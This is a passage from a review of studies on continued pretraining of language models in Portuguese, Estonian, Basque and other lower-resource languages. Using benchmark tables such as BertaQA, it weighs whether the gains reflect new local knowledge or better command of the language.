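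That extra gain can't be attributed to local knowledge alone. The "Brazil" category has four exams (one a graduate admission test in computer science), two proverb tasks, and five tasks on the sentiment or offensiveness of tweets, comments and product reviews. Recognising an insult in an Instagram comment depends on slang at least as much as on facts about Brazil. None of these tasks has an English version in *PoETa v2*, so they can't be compared across languages as the BIG-Bench tasks were. Llama 2's near-equal scores on translated logic puzzles don't prove that it could understand Brazilian tweets.

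Curió 1.1B's results are hard to interpret. It got much better at BIG-Bench in Portuguese and slightly worse on the Brazilian tasks, which could mean that a model this small learned the language but lacked the capacity to store the facts. But its average score on the exam category was −0.8, slightly below random guessing, so those questions were probably too hard for it to show any knowledge it had. Its large gain in reasoning is also suspect, since the same subtraction puts TinyLlama at about −7. Almeida and colleagues saw another small Portuguese model, Tucano, score below chance because it sometimes answered "C" when the only choices were A and B. If TinyLlama made similar mistakes, some of the gain may come only from learning the format.

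### Prior exposure as an explanation

LLaMA-7B and Llama 2 7B are the same size and scored about the same on BIG-Bench in English, but Llama 2 7B scored more than twice as high in Portuguese. The most likely reason is that LLaMA-7B had seen less Portuguese in pretraining. According to *LLaMA* (2023), two-thirds of the model's training mix came from Common Crawl, filtered to keep only pages that a classifier identified as English. The main known source of Portuguese was Wikipedia, which made up only 4.5% of the mix. Almeida and colleagues therefore attribute Sabiá's large gain to Portuguese content that LLaMA-7B had hardly seen.

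On this account, continued pretraining adds both linguistic competence and local knowledge. A base model that has seen very little of the target language gains mostly competence, and its scores rise on almost everything. A base model that can already read the language has less competence to gain, so a larger share of its improvement looks like local knowledge. The near-constant extra gain on Brazilian tasks fits this account well.

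The exposure is surprisingly small, since the 0.09% share in *Llama 2* (2023) implies only about 1.8 billion tokens. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini call it "minimal" and put it at 0.05%, or about 10 billion tokens, although 0.05% of 2 trillion is 1 billion. *PoETa v2*, which all three also co-wrote, treats the same model as already fairly multilingual. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the second is inferred from the model's scores, so using it to explain those scores is partly circular.

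Related languages may also have helped. French, Spanish, Italian, Catalan, Romanian and Portuguese together make up 0.56% of Llama 2's documents, which would be about 11 billion tokens, close to the amount of Portuguese that Sabiá was trained on. GPT-J improved on translated Portuguese tests after training on Spanish, which suggests that training on one language can help with a related one.

Three pairs of models can't establish the account, and only two are useful here because Curió 1.1B is too weak to reveal much about local knowledge. Sabiá-7B and Curió 7B differ in their base models and in the amount and source of their Portuguese text, and each is a single training run. Curió's smaller gain could come from poorer text as easily as from a better-prepared base model. A cleaner test would train two base models with different prior exposure to the target language on the same new text.

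### An Estonian test with two base models

In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B. About 40% of Apertus's original pretraining data was in languages other than English. For the Llama 3 family, that share is about 8%, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025). Both models were trained on the same mixture of 35.7 billion tokens, of which 8.6 billion were Estonian and the rest were English, code, mathematics and texts with instructions added. A shorter warm-up phase beforehand brought the total to about 48 billion tokens.

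Two of the tests exist in both languages. Belebele has questions about short passages, and WinoGrande has questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after continued pretraining.

| Test | Origin of the Estonian version | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, in Estonian | Translated | 67.0 → 77.2 | 76.8 → 78.8 |
| Belebele, in English | | 87.3 → 87.0 | 82.7 → 84.3 |
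| WinoGrande, in Estonian | Translated | 59.6 → 74.0 | 71.1 → 75.2 |
| WinoGrande, in English | | 78.5 → 76.6 | 76.1 → 76.3 |
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | Translated | 53.2 → 75.2 | 67.8 → 73.0 |
| Trivia | Native | 30.0 → 44.9 | 32.9 → 38.9 |
| National exams | Native | 44.7 → 57.0 | 60.7 → 63.6 |
| Grammar correction | Native | 65.8 → 87.5 | 78.9 → 83.4 |
| Declension | Native | 58.7 → 61.9 | 47.8 → 52.3 |

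The parallel tests support the first half of the account. Before training, Llama 3.1 scored about 20 points lower in Estonian than in English on both tests. Training narrowed the gap to about 10 points on Belebele and under 3 on WinoGrande, while its English scores barely changed. Apertus started only 5 or 6 points behind and had much less to gain. Across all eight Estonian tests, which also include the common-sense test Global PIQA, Llama's average rose from 54.0 to 69.5 and Apertus's from 63.6 to 68.0.

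Llama 3.1 therefore finished slightly ahead, despite having started nearly 10 points behind. Dorkin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability in the target language before adaptation may not be the best predictor of its ability afterwards, and cite *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a study of African languages, as support. Llama 3.1 scored higher in English, so it may have had more ability to draw on once it could read Estonian. Prior exposure to the target language seems to predict the size of the gain better than it predicts the final score.

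The second half, that a larger part of a well-prepared model's gain is local knowledge, has much less support. Apertus gained an average of 4.5 points on trivia and exams and 3.8 on the three translated tests, while Llama 3.1 gained 13.6 and 15.5. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are less than two points, and the tests differ in difficulty and number of choices. Dorkin and colleagues also say that they did not specifically test knowledge of Estonian culture, because no established test of it existed.

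The trivia results are harder to explain. Both models trained on the same Estonian text, yet Llama 3.1 gained 14.9 points and Apertus 6.0. If the gains came only from new facts in that text, they should have been closer. Part of Llama's gain may come from general facts it had learned in English and could now recall in Estonian, which would again be a gain in competence. On the exams, Apertus stayed 6.6 points ahead of Llama even though the two had similar Belebele scores in Estonian, so Apertus's earlier training may have included something that the new text did not provide.

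### What the models lost

The researchers also trained a version of Llama 3.1 on the Estonian text alone. Its English scores fell from 87.3 to 78.6 on Belebele and from 64.9 to 50.2 on a corrected version of MMLU. Its Estonian Belebele score stayed at 67.0. The gap between the languages on Belebele therefore shrank by almost 9 points only because the model got worse in English, which was also part of the reason the gap shrank for Curió 7B.

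The Estonian-only model did learn some Estonian. It scored 72.8 on the Estonian version of WinoGrande and 75.4 on that of XCOPA, about as high as the model trained on the mixture. On Belebele, better Estonian and a weaker general ability to answer questions about a passage may have cancelled out. On trivia it scored 45.6, against 44.9 for the model trained once on the mixture, so the English, code and mathematics in the mixture don't seem to have contributed to the trivia gain. However, the Estonian-only model also trained on far fewer tokens in total, which makes the two models harder to compare.

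With the full mixture, Llama 3.1 lost only 0.3 to 2.2 points on the three English tests, and Apertus gained slightly on all of them. Losses were larger after the researchers trained both models to follow instructions. Each then did worse on five of six English tests than the instruction-following version from its original developer. Llama 3.1's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 52.4 to 36.6.

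To recover some of the lost performance, Dorkin and colleagues added a "chat vector" to the adapted Llama model. They subtracted the parameters of Meta's base model from those of its instruction-following version, and added half of the difference to their own model. This restored the English mathematics score to its original level, but not the TruthfulQA score. It also raised Estonian scores, including the national exam score, which rose from 50.9 to 63.3. The trivia score rose only from 42.5 to 42.9.

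The chat vector comes from two models that were both poor at Estonian, so it is unlikely to contain many facts about Estonia. Adding it still raised native exam scores by 12 points, which suggests that these scores depend heavily on following instructions and reasoning through a question. Trivia scores seem to depend much more on what the model knows, so trivia is the better test of whether continued pretraining has added facts.

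## Local and global questions asked in two languages

Dorkin and colleagues had no English version of their Estonian trivia questions, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from new facts and how much from better Estonian. The Basque trivia test *BertaQA* avoids this problem because its local and global questions exist in both Basque and English. In 2024, Etxaniz and colleagues tested Llama 2 on it before and after continued pretraining on Basque, and their result is probably the clearest evidence so far that continued pretraining can add local knowledge.

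### The test and the models

The test has 2,364 local and 2,392 global questions, each with three choices, so guessing gives 33.3%. The questions cover eight subject areas, from literature to science. Each area has about 300 questions of each kind, with a similar mix of easy, medium and hard. Both kinds come from the same Basque sources, where they were already labelled as local or global. The shared sources and similar mix make the two groups far easier to compare than the native and translated tests in Poeta.

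The adapted models, called Latxa, start from the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues report in *Latxa* that the Basque corpus has 4.3 million documents and 4.2 billion tokens. News is the largest part of it. For *BertaQA*, each prompt contained five solved examples, and the model's answer was the choice it gave the highest probability.

The English version is the key test because better Basque does not help a model understand a question in English. If a model answers more English questions about the Basque Country correctly after training on Basque text, it has almost certainly learned something about the region. In the earlier notation, training on Basque should leave *e* (comprehension of English) unchanged or lower it, so a higher English score has to come from *k* (knowledge).

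### Scores in both languages

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after continued pretraining on Basque.

| Llama 2 | Questions in | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | English | 41.5 → 47.7 | 64.3 → 53.3 |
| 7B | Basque | 34.9 → 49.5 | 37.1 → 50.8 |
| 13B | English | 43.6 → 56.6 | 70.4 → 67.5 |
| 13B | Basque | 34.1 → 60.2 | 43.8 → 65.5 |
| 70B | English | 49.2 → 62.6 | 77.7 → 73.6 |
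| 70B | Basque | 37.4 → 64.9 | 54.2 → 72.2 |

On local questions in English, the gains were 6.2, 13.0 and 13.5 points. If the answers are treated as independent, the smallest gain is roughly four standard errors and the largest roughly nine, so the gains are too large to be chance. Etxaniz and colleagues describe this as the first solid evidence that knowledge can move from a language with little text to one with a lot.

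Global scores in English fell at all three sizes, most at 7 billion parameters, where the model lost 11 points. The models may have forgotten facts or become worse at English. Either would probably have lowered their local scores too, so they may have learned more about the Basque Country than their gains on local questions in English suggest. A general improvement in ability cannot explain these gains, since it should have raised global scores too.

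The English questions are full of Basque names and titles, which a better command of Basque might help with. The translators discarded the questions that depend on knowing Basque, but some help could remain. At 70 billion parameters, the largest local gain in English was in Basque language and literature (45.6 to 76.4), followed by film and television (44.0 to 65.8). Geography and history gained least (54.3 to 58.0). Better Basque probably doesn't explain much of the overall gain, because the average gain is still about 11 points without the language and literature questions.

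Another possibility is that the Basque corpus contained the quiz itself. Etxaniz and colleagues searched the web for the exact wording of some questions and found no match. The scores are also evidence against this, because a model that had memorised the quiz in Basque should have done better in Basque than in English on global questions as well as local ones, and none of the adapted models did.

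Scores on the global questions rose by 13.7, 21.7 and 18.0 points in Basque. The models did worse on the same questions in English, so they had probably become better at understanding the questions in Basque without learning much more about James Bond or the World Cup.

### The 70-billion-parameter model in detail

Llama 2 70B gained 27.5 points on local questions in Basque. The calculation below is this report's own estimate of where those points came from, based on the published scores.

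Guessing earns 33.3 points, so the scores here are given as points above that. On global questions, the base model scored 44.3 in English and 20.9 in Basque, so in Basque it could use about 47% of the knowledge it showed in English. After training, the share was 97%. On local questions, the share rose from 26% (4.1 in Basque and 15.8 in English) to 108% (31.5 in Basque and 29.3 in English).

If the training had changed only this share, and the model knew no more about the Basque Country than before, its local score in Basque would have risen by 13.0 points. If the training had instead added the local knowledge and left the share at 26%, the score would have risen by only 3.5 points, because the model would have misunderstood most of the questions about its new facts. Neither change alone accounts for half of the gain, and the remaining 11.0 points required both.

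The share reflects more than comprehension. It ended above 100%, and a model can hardly understand Basque better than English after training on 4.2 billion Basque tokens, so some of the local facts must have been easier for the model to recall in Basque.

### Knowledge that stays partly in one language

All three adapted models answered local questions better in Basque than in English, by 1.7 to 3.6 points, and global questions better in English than in Basque, by 1.4 to 2.5 points. These differences are small, at most about three standard errors each, but consistent across the three models. Every other model Etxaniz and colleagues tested did better in English on both kinds of question. They conclude that a language model does not store knowledge independently of language, and that it tends to answer best in the language in which it learned the relevant facts. Zhang and colleagues report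 a similar advantage for the local language across 13 languages, after allowing for weaker proficiency.

Translation could also produce a pattern like this if it made the local questions harder, but it doesn't seem to have changed their difficulty much. Claude 3 Opus, one of the two strongest models in the comparison, scored 71.9% on them in English and 71.3% in Basque. The local questions are longer in English, averaging 54 characters against 49 in Basque, while global questions average 48 in both. The translators may have added explanations, as in a question about a castle in Bayonne that gives both its Basque and its French name in English. Any effect of translation on difficulty would also be present both before and after training, so it would largely cancel out of the gains.

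If some knowledge stays in one language, the global scores are harder to interpret. The argument above was that a model whose global scores fall in English and rise in Basque must have improved its Basque. But part of the rise could come from facts that the model already knew in English and learned again from Basque text.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun et al., 2026) measured this effect in Persian. The study continued the pretraining of a small English model, with 572 million parameters, on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, then repeated the training after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of its 500 test facts. Each question had five choices. Of the facts that each model answered correctly in English, the model trained on the full Persian text also answered 59.7% correctly in Persian, the model trained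 with the deletions answered 39.9%, and the original English model, which had seen no Persian, answered 27.5%. So about 12 points of the gain came from English knowledge that had become usable in Persian, and about 20 came from Persian text about the subjects of the test facts.

If the same is true of Basque, better comprehension explains only part of the global gain in Basque. It is uncertain how far the comparison holds, because the Persian model is more than ten times smaller than the smallest Latxa model. Oji and colleagues also point out that Persian and English share no script, which may make it harder for a model to connect a person's names in the two languages. Basque and English both use the Latin alphabet.

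The same experiment also suggests that multiple-choice scores can overstate knowledge. The model that had never read about the subjects in Persian scored 32.4% in Persian when the wrong answers were chosen to be close to the right one, and 42.4% when they were drawn at random from the same kind of fact. A loose association, such as linking a Persian name with Iranian cities, was enough for some of the easier questions. Some local questions in *BertaQA* are hard to answer this way, such as the one that offers three small places in Navarre as the birthplace of the pelota player Julian Retegi. Others are easier to answer by association, so part of the local gain may come from familiarity with Basque names rather than knowledge of exact facts.

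### Translating the questions first

Developers often translate questions into English before giving them to an English-trained model. Etxaniz and colleagues tried this with the Basque version of *BertaQA*, once with a separate machine translation system (NLLB-200) and once with the model's own translations. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with asking in Basque.

| Model | Machine translation: local | Machine translation: global | Own translation: local | Own translation: global |
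|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +2.5 | +18.3 | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | +5.3 | +16.8 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| Latxa 7B | −13.7 | −6.5 | −5.1 | −0.8 |
| Latxa 70B | −18.6 | −6.8 | −4.7 | −1.8 |

Machine translation helped Llama 2 a great deal with global questions and only a little with local ones, as one would expect if the unadapted model didn't know Basque but knew many of the global answers. It didn't know the local answers either, and translation can't supply them. Most earlier studies of this method used only global questions, so Etxaniz and colleagues suspect that those studies overstated its benefits.

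Translation mostly lowered the adapted models' scores, especially on local questions. Latxa 70B scored 62.6% on local questions translated by professionals and 46.3% on the same questions translated by machine. On global questions, the drop was only about 8 points. Machine translation probably garbled many of the Basque names that a model with local knowledge needs to recognise. With Latxa 70B's own translations, the local score was 60.2%, close to the result with professional translations.

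### Newer Basque models

Llama 2 is only one model family, and an old one by now. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), a team that included several of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*. They used the same 4.3 million documents, about 3.5 billion tokens with Llama 3.1's tokenizer. They trained the 8-billion-parameter base model on this text alone, and the 70-billion-parameter instruction-following model on the same text plus English instructions that the model had generated itself.

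| Model | Questions in | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 49.1 → 61.7 | 75.6 → 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Basque | 43.7 → 65.7 | 63.3 → 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | English | 57.0 → 74.7 | 85.5 → 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Basque | 53.5 → 77.7 | 83.5 → 87.4 |

Scores on local questions in English rose again, by 12.6 and 17.7 points. This time global scores in English did not fall, so a model can learn about the Basque Country without losing general knowledge. After training, the 70B model beat GPT-4o on local questions in Basque (77.7% against 74.8%) but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet (80.5%).

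Before any adaptation, both Llama 3.1 models could read Basque much better than Llama 2, so they can be used to test the previous section's account of prior exposure. If that account is right, knowledge should make up a larger share of the gain on local questions when the base model was already good at Basque. The table shows the results for all three models, using the same calculation as for Llama 2 70B. The second column shows how much of the base model's global knowledge in English it could also use in Basque. The other columns break down the gain on local questions in Basque, in points.

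| Model | Share usable in Basque before training | Total local gain | From better use of Basque alone | From new knowledge alone | Needing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 47% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 22.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 96% | 24.2 | 5.2 | 15.1 | 3.9 |

The results fit the account. The total gain hardly changes, but its main source shifts from language to knowledge as the base model's Basque improves. However, there are only three models, and they differ in size, generation and whether they had been trained to follow instructions.

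Sainz and colleagues also ran what was in effect a control experiment. They had a Basque model translate a million of Llama's English instructions and answers into Basque, about 500 million tokens, and trained some models on these without the corpus of original Basque text. The translations give practice in Basque but should contain hardly anything new about the Basque Country. With these instructions alone, the base 8B model's global score in Basque rose from 63.3 to 67.4, while its local score fell from 43.7 to 43.0. When they added the Basque corpus to the same instructions, the local score reached 62.7.

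The contrast held across all 20 of their 8B models. On local questions in English, the six models trained without the Basque corpus scored 47.4 to 50.5, and the 14 trained with it 58.6 to 63.2. The corpus is about seven times larger than the translated instructions, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. But less practice in Basque could hardly explain a gap on questions asked in English.

*Latxa Qwen3.5 4B*, a model card from HiTZ, the Basque research centre where the BertaQA team works, reports results for small models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Training Qwen3-VL-4B on Basque raised its local score in Basque from 40.3 to 53.4 and its global score from 60.7 to 69.1. Qwen3.5-4B, trained on Catalan and Galician as well, went from 40.7 to 62.8 on local questions and from 65.1 to 73.5 on global ones. Local scores rose more than global scores in both cases, as with the Llama models. The card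 has no English scores, so the larger local gains could still come partly from a better understanding of harder questions.

### Transfer into English in other languages

Outside Basque there is much less evidence that continued pretraining adds knowledge that a model can use in English, and some of it suggests the opposite. Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2024), in *UCCIX*, continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on Irish and wrote a set of 60 questions about Ireland in both languages. Accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.9% on the Irish version but fell from 44.4% to 37.0% on the English version. The test can't show much about stored knowledge, because each question comes with a paragraph that contains the answer, and the fall in English amounts to about four questions. The model also got much worse in English generally. Its score on Natural Questions, a test of general facts, fell from 30.7% to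 16.7%, a far larger loss than Latxa 13B had on global questions.

A Korean experiment is also inconclusive. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), further training on Korean statements did not improve a model's factual scores in Korean or English. The statements were not directly related to the test questions, and the model may already have known the facts in Korean, so there may have been nothing new to transfer.

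The strongest contrary result comes from medicine. *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation* (2025) followed a 13-billion-parameter model, llm-jp-3-13B, as it trained on Japanese biomedical text. Accuracy on facts from that text rose by 30.2 points in Japanese, or 18.9 points when the Japanese questions paraphrased the original wording, but by only 3.1 points in English. Training on English text raised accuracy on Japanese questions by only 3.6 points.

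Several differences could explain why facts learned in Basque transferred to English so much more easily. A Basque novelist or footballer appears in many news articles, whereas a particular biomedical finding may appear once or twice. Names also look much the same in Basque and English, so a model that learned about Bernardo Atxaga from Basque newspapers will see the same name in an English question, but Japanese writes most names and terms in another script. Nobody has yet separated these causes, but they make a flat score on the English version hard to interpret for languages like Japanese, because the model may have learned the facts and be unable to recall them in English. A gain on the English version is still good evidence of new knowledge.

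## Tests of grammar, fluency and translation

*BertaQA* measures only indirectly how much Basque the models learned, because it asks trivia questions. Researchers can also test language skills directly by measuring how well a model predicts text, whether it prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, how it does on exams for language learners, and how well it writes and translates. Gains on these tests are often large, but there is little good evidence comparing models' grammar before and after continued pretraining.

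### Perplexity

Perplexity is computed from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a text it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. The measure is cheap, since any unseen text will do, but it depends on how a model splits words into tokens, so models with different tokenizers can't be compared directly.

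Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA Beyond English*, continued the pretraining of LLaMA on three amounts of Chinese web text. They compared the resulting models with Open Chinese LLaMA, which other developers had trained on 100 billion tokens, including some English and code.

| Further training | Perplexity in Chinese | Perplexity in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 14.7 |
| About 5 million tokens | 8.7 | 15.6 |
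| About 50 million tokens | 6.6 | 29.6 |
| About 500 million tokens | 5.2 | 198.8 |
| 100 billion tokens, some of them English and code | 3.9 | 15.0 |

Continued pretraining on half a billion tokens of Chinese nearly halved the model's perplexity in Chinese but severely damaged its English. Open Chinese LLaMA avoided that loss, probably because its training text included English.

Large falls in perplexity probably reflect learning of the language much more than learning of local facts. If one token in 50 depended on a local fact, and training raised the model's probability for each of those tokens from 1/100 to 1/2, perplexity would fall by only about 8%. Elhady and colleagues measured a fall of 86% in Basque. A model could therefore reach a low perplexity while knowing few local facts. Later experiments on the training text also show that models with equal perplexity can have unequal task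 scores.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The cat sleeps" and "The cat sleep". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50% on average. The model doesn't have to answer a question or follow a format, and world knowledge hardly helps.

Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical works less well. According to *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), earlier studies found that models asked this way scored near chance and tended to answer yes. Chat models also keep grammatical knowledge that they don't express in conversation, although researchers had shown this only for English.

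*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) has more than 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages, all testing subject-verb agreement. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls it fairly simple, because models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8% on it across European languages. Models that small can't store many facts, so the test needs little knowledge. It also leaves little room for a good model to improve.

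The most direct before-and-after comparison is in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. In *Family Matters*, Kunz, Debess and Simonsen (2025) continued pretraining two small English models, with 135 and 360 million parameters, on 95 million words of Faroese. They tested the models on five sets of grammar pairs and five comprehension sets in the same format, covering sentiment, topic and questions about a passage. The table gives the percentage correct before and after this training.

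| Test | 135M model | 360M model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 66.8 → 95.1 | 70.7 → 96.3 |
| Verb placement | 52.2 → 92.8 | 58.0 → 94.4 |
| Mean of the five grammar sets | 57.4 → 87.3 | 61.0 → 89.2 |
| Mean of the five comprehension sets | 54.1 → 63.2 | 57.2 → 66.3 |
| Questions about a passage, with wrong answers written by GPT-4 | 32.9 → 52.4 | 35.5 → 51.8 |

Grammar scores rose by almost 30 points and comprehension scores by about 9. On the hardest comprehension set, the adapted models still scored at about chance. The unadapted Apertus 8B, a far larger multilingual model, had almost the same grammar score as the adapted 135M model (87.2) but got 97.4% on that set. A model's grammar can thus improve a great deal while it still understands little of what it reads. The study did not test knowledge of the Faroe Islands.

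Evidence from larger models is less direct. *UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 5,696 Urdu pairs. Alif, an 8-billion-parameter model with continued pretraining on Urdu, scored 93.3% on average, against 90.7% for Llama 3 8B. The gains were largest on word order (90.1 to 97.0) and subject–verb agreement (76.6 to 83.1), while the score for marking direct objects fell slightly (92.6 to 91.3). The comparison is imperfect because Alif started from Llama 3.1 and its developers also trained it to follow instructions. Instruction training lowered the scores of the smaller Gemma models in the same study, so Alif may have gained more from the Urdu text than this comparison suggests. Llama 3 8B also handled most Urdu grammar well already, which left little room for improvement.

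*TatBLiMP* (Saetov and Gaynullin, 2026) tested models on 1,248 minimal pairs in Tatar. Tweety-7B, an adaptation of Mistral, scored 95.6%, while general models with 30 to 120 billion parameters scored between 80% and 92%. A model with 125 million parameters, trained only on Tatar, reached 97.4%. Training on Tatar evidently matters more for this test than size does, but the paper didn't test Mistral itself, so the gain from continued pretraining is unknown.

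There is little direct evidence on syntax. The Faroese models are 20 to 50 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter models in most of the other experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of more typical size, made a large gain on Estonian grammar correction, but that test is multiple-choice, so the score can also reflect other abilities. For example, when Dorkin and colleagues added the chat vector to their instruction-following model, its grammar score rose from 69.2 to 83.1, although the vector came from models that were poor at Estonian.

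### Language exams and knowledge tests in Basque

Etxaniz and colleagues compared Llama 2 with the adapted Latxa models on four tests written in Basque:

- **Proficiency:** 5,169 questions on grammar, vocabulary, spelling and similar skills from past papers for the official certificate of advanced Basque.
- **Reading:** 352 questions from the same exams, on passages that average more than 5,000 characters.
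- **Trivia:** 1,715 questions, many of them about the Basque Country.
- **Public-service exams:** 16,774 questions for jobs in bodies such as the Basque health service and city councils, with many on local services and law.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after continued pretraining. Guessing scores between 25% and 27% on each test, so gains on different tests can be compared almost directly.

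| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency | 24.1 → 30.3 | 25.9 → 44.1 | 24.2 → 60.7 |
| Reading | 27.3 → 25.0 | 29.0 → 32.7 | 27.8 → 50.6 |
| Trivia | 29.5 → 42.2 | 33.5 → 56.4 | 38.4 → 62.5 |
| Public-service exams | 28.8 → 33.8 | 29.7 → 43.7 | 33.1 → 51.9 |

The 70-billion-parameter model gained most on the proficiency test (36.5 points), followed by trivia (24.0), reading (22.7) and the public-service exams (18.8). All three base models had scored at chance on proficiency, so nearly all of the adapted models' ability on that test must have come from the Basque text. This is strong evidence that continued pretraining improves command of the language itself.

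At the smaller sizes, by contrast, scores rose more on trivia than on proficiency. Trivia questions are usually short and simple, so a model can answer them with modest Basque, while an advanced exam tests fine distinctions of usage. All three models trained on the same corpus, but the largest learned far more of these distinctions. A tiny model may be able to learn basic grammatical agreement, but advanced vocabulary and idiom seem to need a bigger one.

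The public-service exams require the most specialised local knowledge, and scores on them rose least in the 70-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that the corpus is mostly news and general web text, with little on administrative law. Some of the gain could also come from better Basque rather than more knowledge. The exam collection includes 18,000 questions in Spanish, mostly parallel to the Basque ones, which could have helped to separate the two effects, but Etxaniz and colleagues used only the Basque version.

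GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest commercial models, scored 56.7% on proficiency, below Latxa 70B, but was well ahead on reading (75.9%), trivia (73.1%) and the public-service exams (70.2%). Within the trivia test, Latxa 70B led only on language and literature, by 70.3% to 66.9%, and trailed by 46.6% to 84.7% on mathematics and computing. Etxaniz and colleagues conclude that a model's linguistic competence does not determine its other abilities in that language. Consistent with this, Latxa's score rose by 35 points on language and literature but by only 10 on mathematics and computing, where most questions take only basic Basque to understand but still have to be solved.

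In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024), continued pretraining on Basque raised the average score of a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Basque tests from 48.8 to 61.2, but the unadapted Llama 3.1 70B averaged 66.0. Because the average combines so many kinds of test, it can't show whether the larger model was better at Basque or simply knew more.

### Ratings of written answers

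Because multiple-choice tests do not require a model to write, Zhao and colleagues had their models complete 453 tasks in Chinese, such as summarising a text or writing a poem. GPT-4 rated each answer from 0 to 3 on five qualities, including fluency and accuracy. They had first trained each model on either 1,000 or 950,000 Chinese instructions with answers.

| Chinese pretraining | Fluency, 1,000 examples | Accuracy, 1,000 examples | Fluency, 950,000 examples | Accuracy, 950,000 examples |
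|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 0.48 | 2.77 | 1.78 |
| About 0.5 billion tokens | 2.07 | 0.74 | 2.80 | 1.81 |
| 100 billion tokens | 2.58 | 1.41 | 2.86 | 1.89 |

With few examples, more pretraining made the answers much more fluent and somewhat more accurate. With 950,000 examples, the differences nearly disappeared.

Zhao and colleagues also tested knowledge with standard exam collections. On the three that include Chinese questions, the original LLaMA 7B did about as well as the versions with 30 billion and 100 billion tokens of further training. Llama 2 7B and LLaMA 13B, neither of which had extra Chinese training, beat Open Chinese LLaMA on two of these and on the English MMLU. The researchers conclude that up to 100 billion tokens of further pretraining does not add much knowledge, and that the better answers come mainly from better command of Chinese.

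The evidence supports their conclusion about language better than the one about knowledge. The exams cover many school and professional subjects, including mathematics and science, and the researchers did not separate questions about China from the rest. Llama 2 learned facts about the Basque Country from a much smaller corpus, so 100 billion tokens should be enough to add some local knowledge. Oddly, better Chinese did not raise the exam scores. The exams may have been too hard for models of this size, in which case a modest gain in knowledge would not have raised the scores either.

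The paper's results for 13 other languages, from Arabic to Vietnamese, show how far fluency can exceed accuracy. After 65,000 instruction examples, the average rating was 2.38 for fluency and 1.07 for accuracy. The models for these languages received only instruction examples, so the results don't measure the effect of continued pretraining.

### Translation

Translation into the target language tests a model's writing, while the English sentence supplies most of the facts. Researchers often score it with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Dorkin and colleagues scored their models on translation both into and out of the target language.

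| Model | English to Estonian | Estonian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5 → 28.1 | 33.7 → 36.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 25.0 → 27.4 | 38.5 → 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Estonian text only | 13.5 → 34.3 | 33.7 → 18.1 |

Llama 3.1 could already translate Estonian into English and gained little in that direction, but its score for writing Estonian more than doubled. Apertus, which started with better Estonian, gained little. The model trained on Estonian alone wrote the best Estonian but lost much of its ability to translate into English. Some of the gain for the models trained on the mixture may come from translation practice, because their warm-up text included about 0.4 billion tokens of paired English and Estonian sentences. Comparisons of Japanese models, covered in the next section, also treat translation from English as a language-specific ability.

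### Why fluency and knowledge can hide each other

A sentence that gives the wrong birthplace for Julian Retegi can be as grammatical as one that gives the right village. Fluency ratings and minimal pairs would not detect the mistake, and perplexity would barely change. Native speakers can distinguish form from content if they rate the two separately. In the Faroese study, two native linguists rated text from four versions of the 360M model that had also been trained on other Scandinavian languages. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average ratings were 3.9 to 4.0 for vocabulary, 3.5 to 3.6 for grammar and 2.9 to 3.0 for meaning. Kunz and colleagues attribute the low ratings for meaning to the limited world knowledge of such small models.

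A model can also get a good knowledge score despite poor grammar, because it can pick the right option without being able to write a correct sentence. In the Estonian study, three unadapted models had similar scores on the Belebele reading test but very different scores for translation into Estonian. Qwen2.5 7B had 66.4% on Belebele and a BLEU of 5.1, Llama 3.1 8B had 67.0% and 13.5, and EuroLLM 9B had 69.9% and 29.0. Someone choosing among them by the reading test alone could pick a model that can barely write Estonian.

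A good grammar score does not guarantee good writing. Saetov and Gaynullin warn that recognising an error is easier than producing natural Tatar. The four Faroese models that the linguists rated had all passed more than 90% of the minimal pairs, but after Kunz and colleagues trained them further on 151 example summaries, many of the models' summaries mixed Faroese with text resembling Danish, Norwegian or Icelandic.

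## Comparisons across many models

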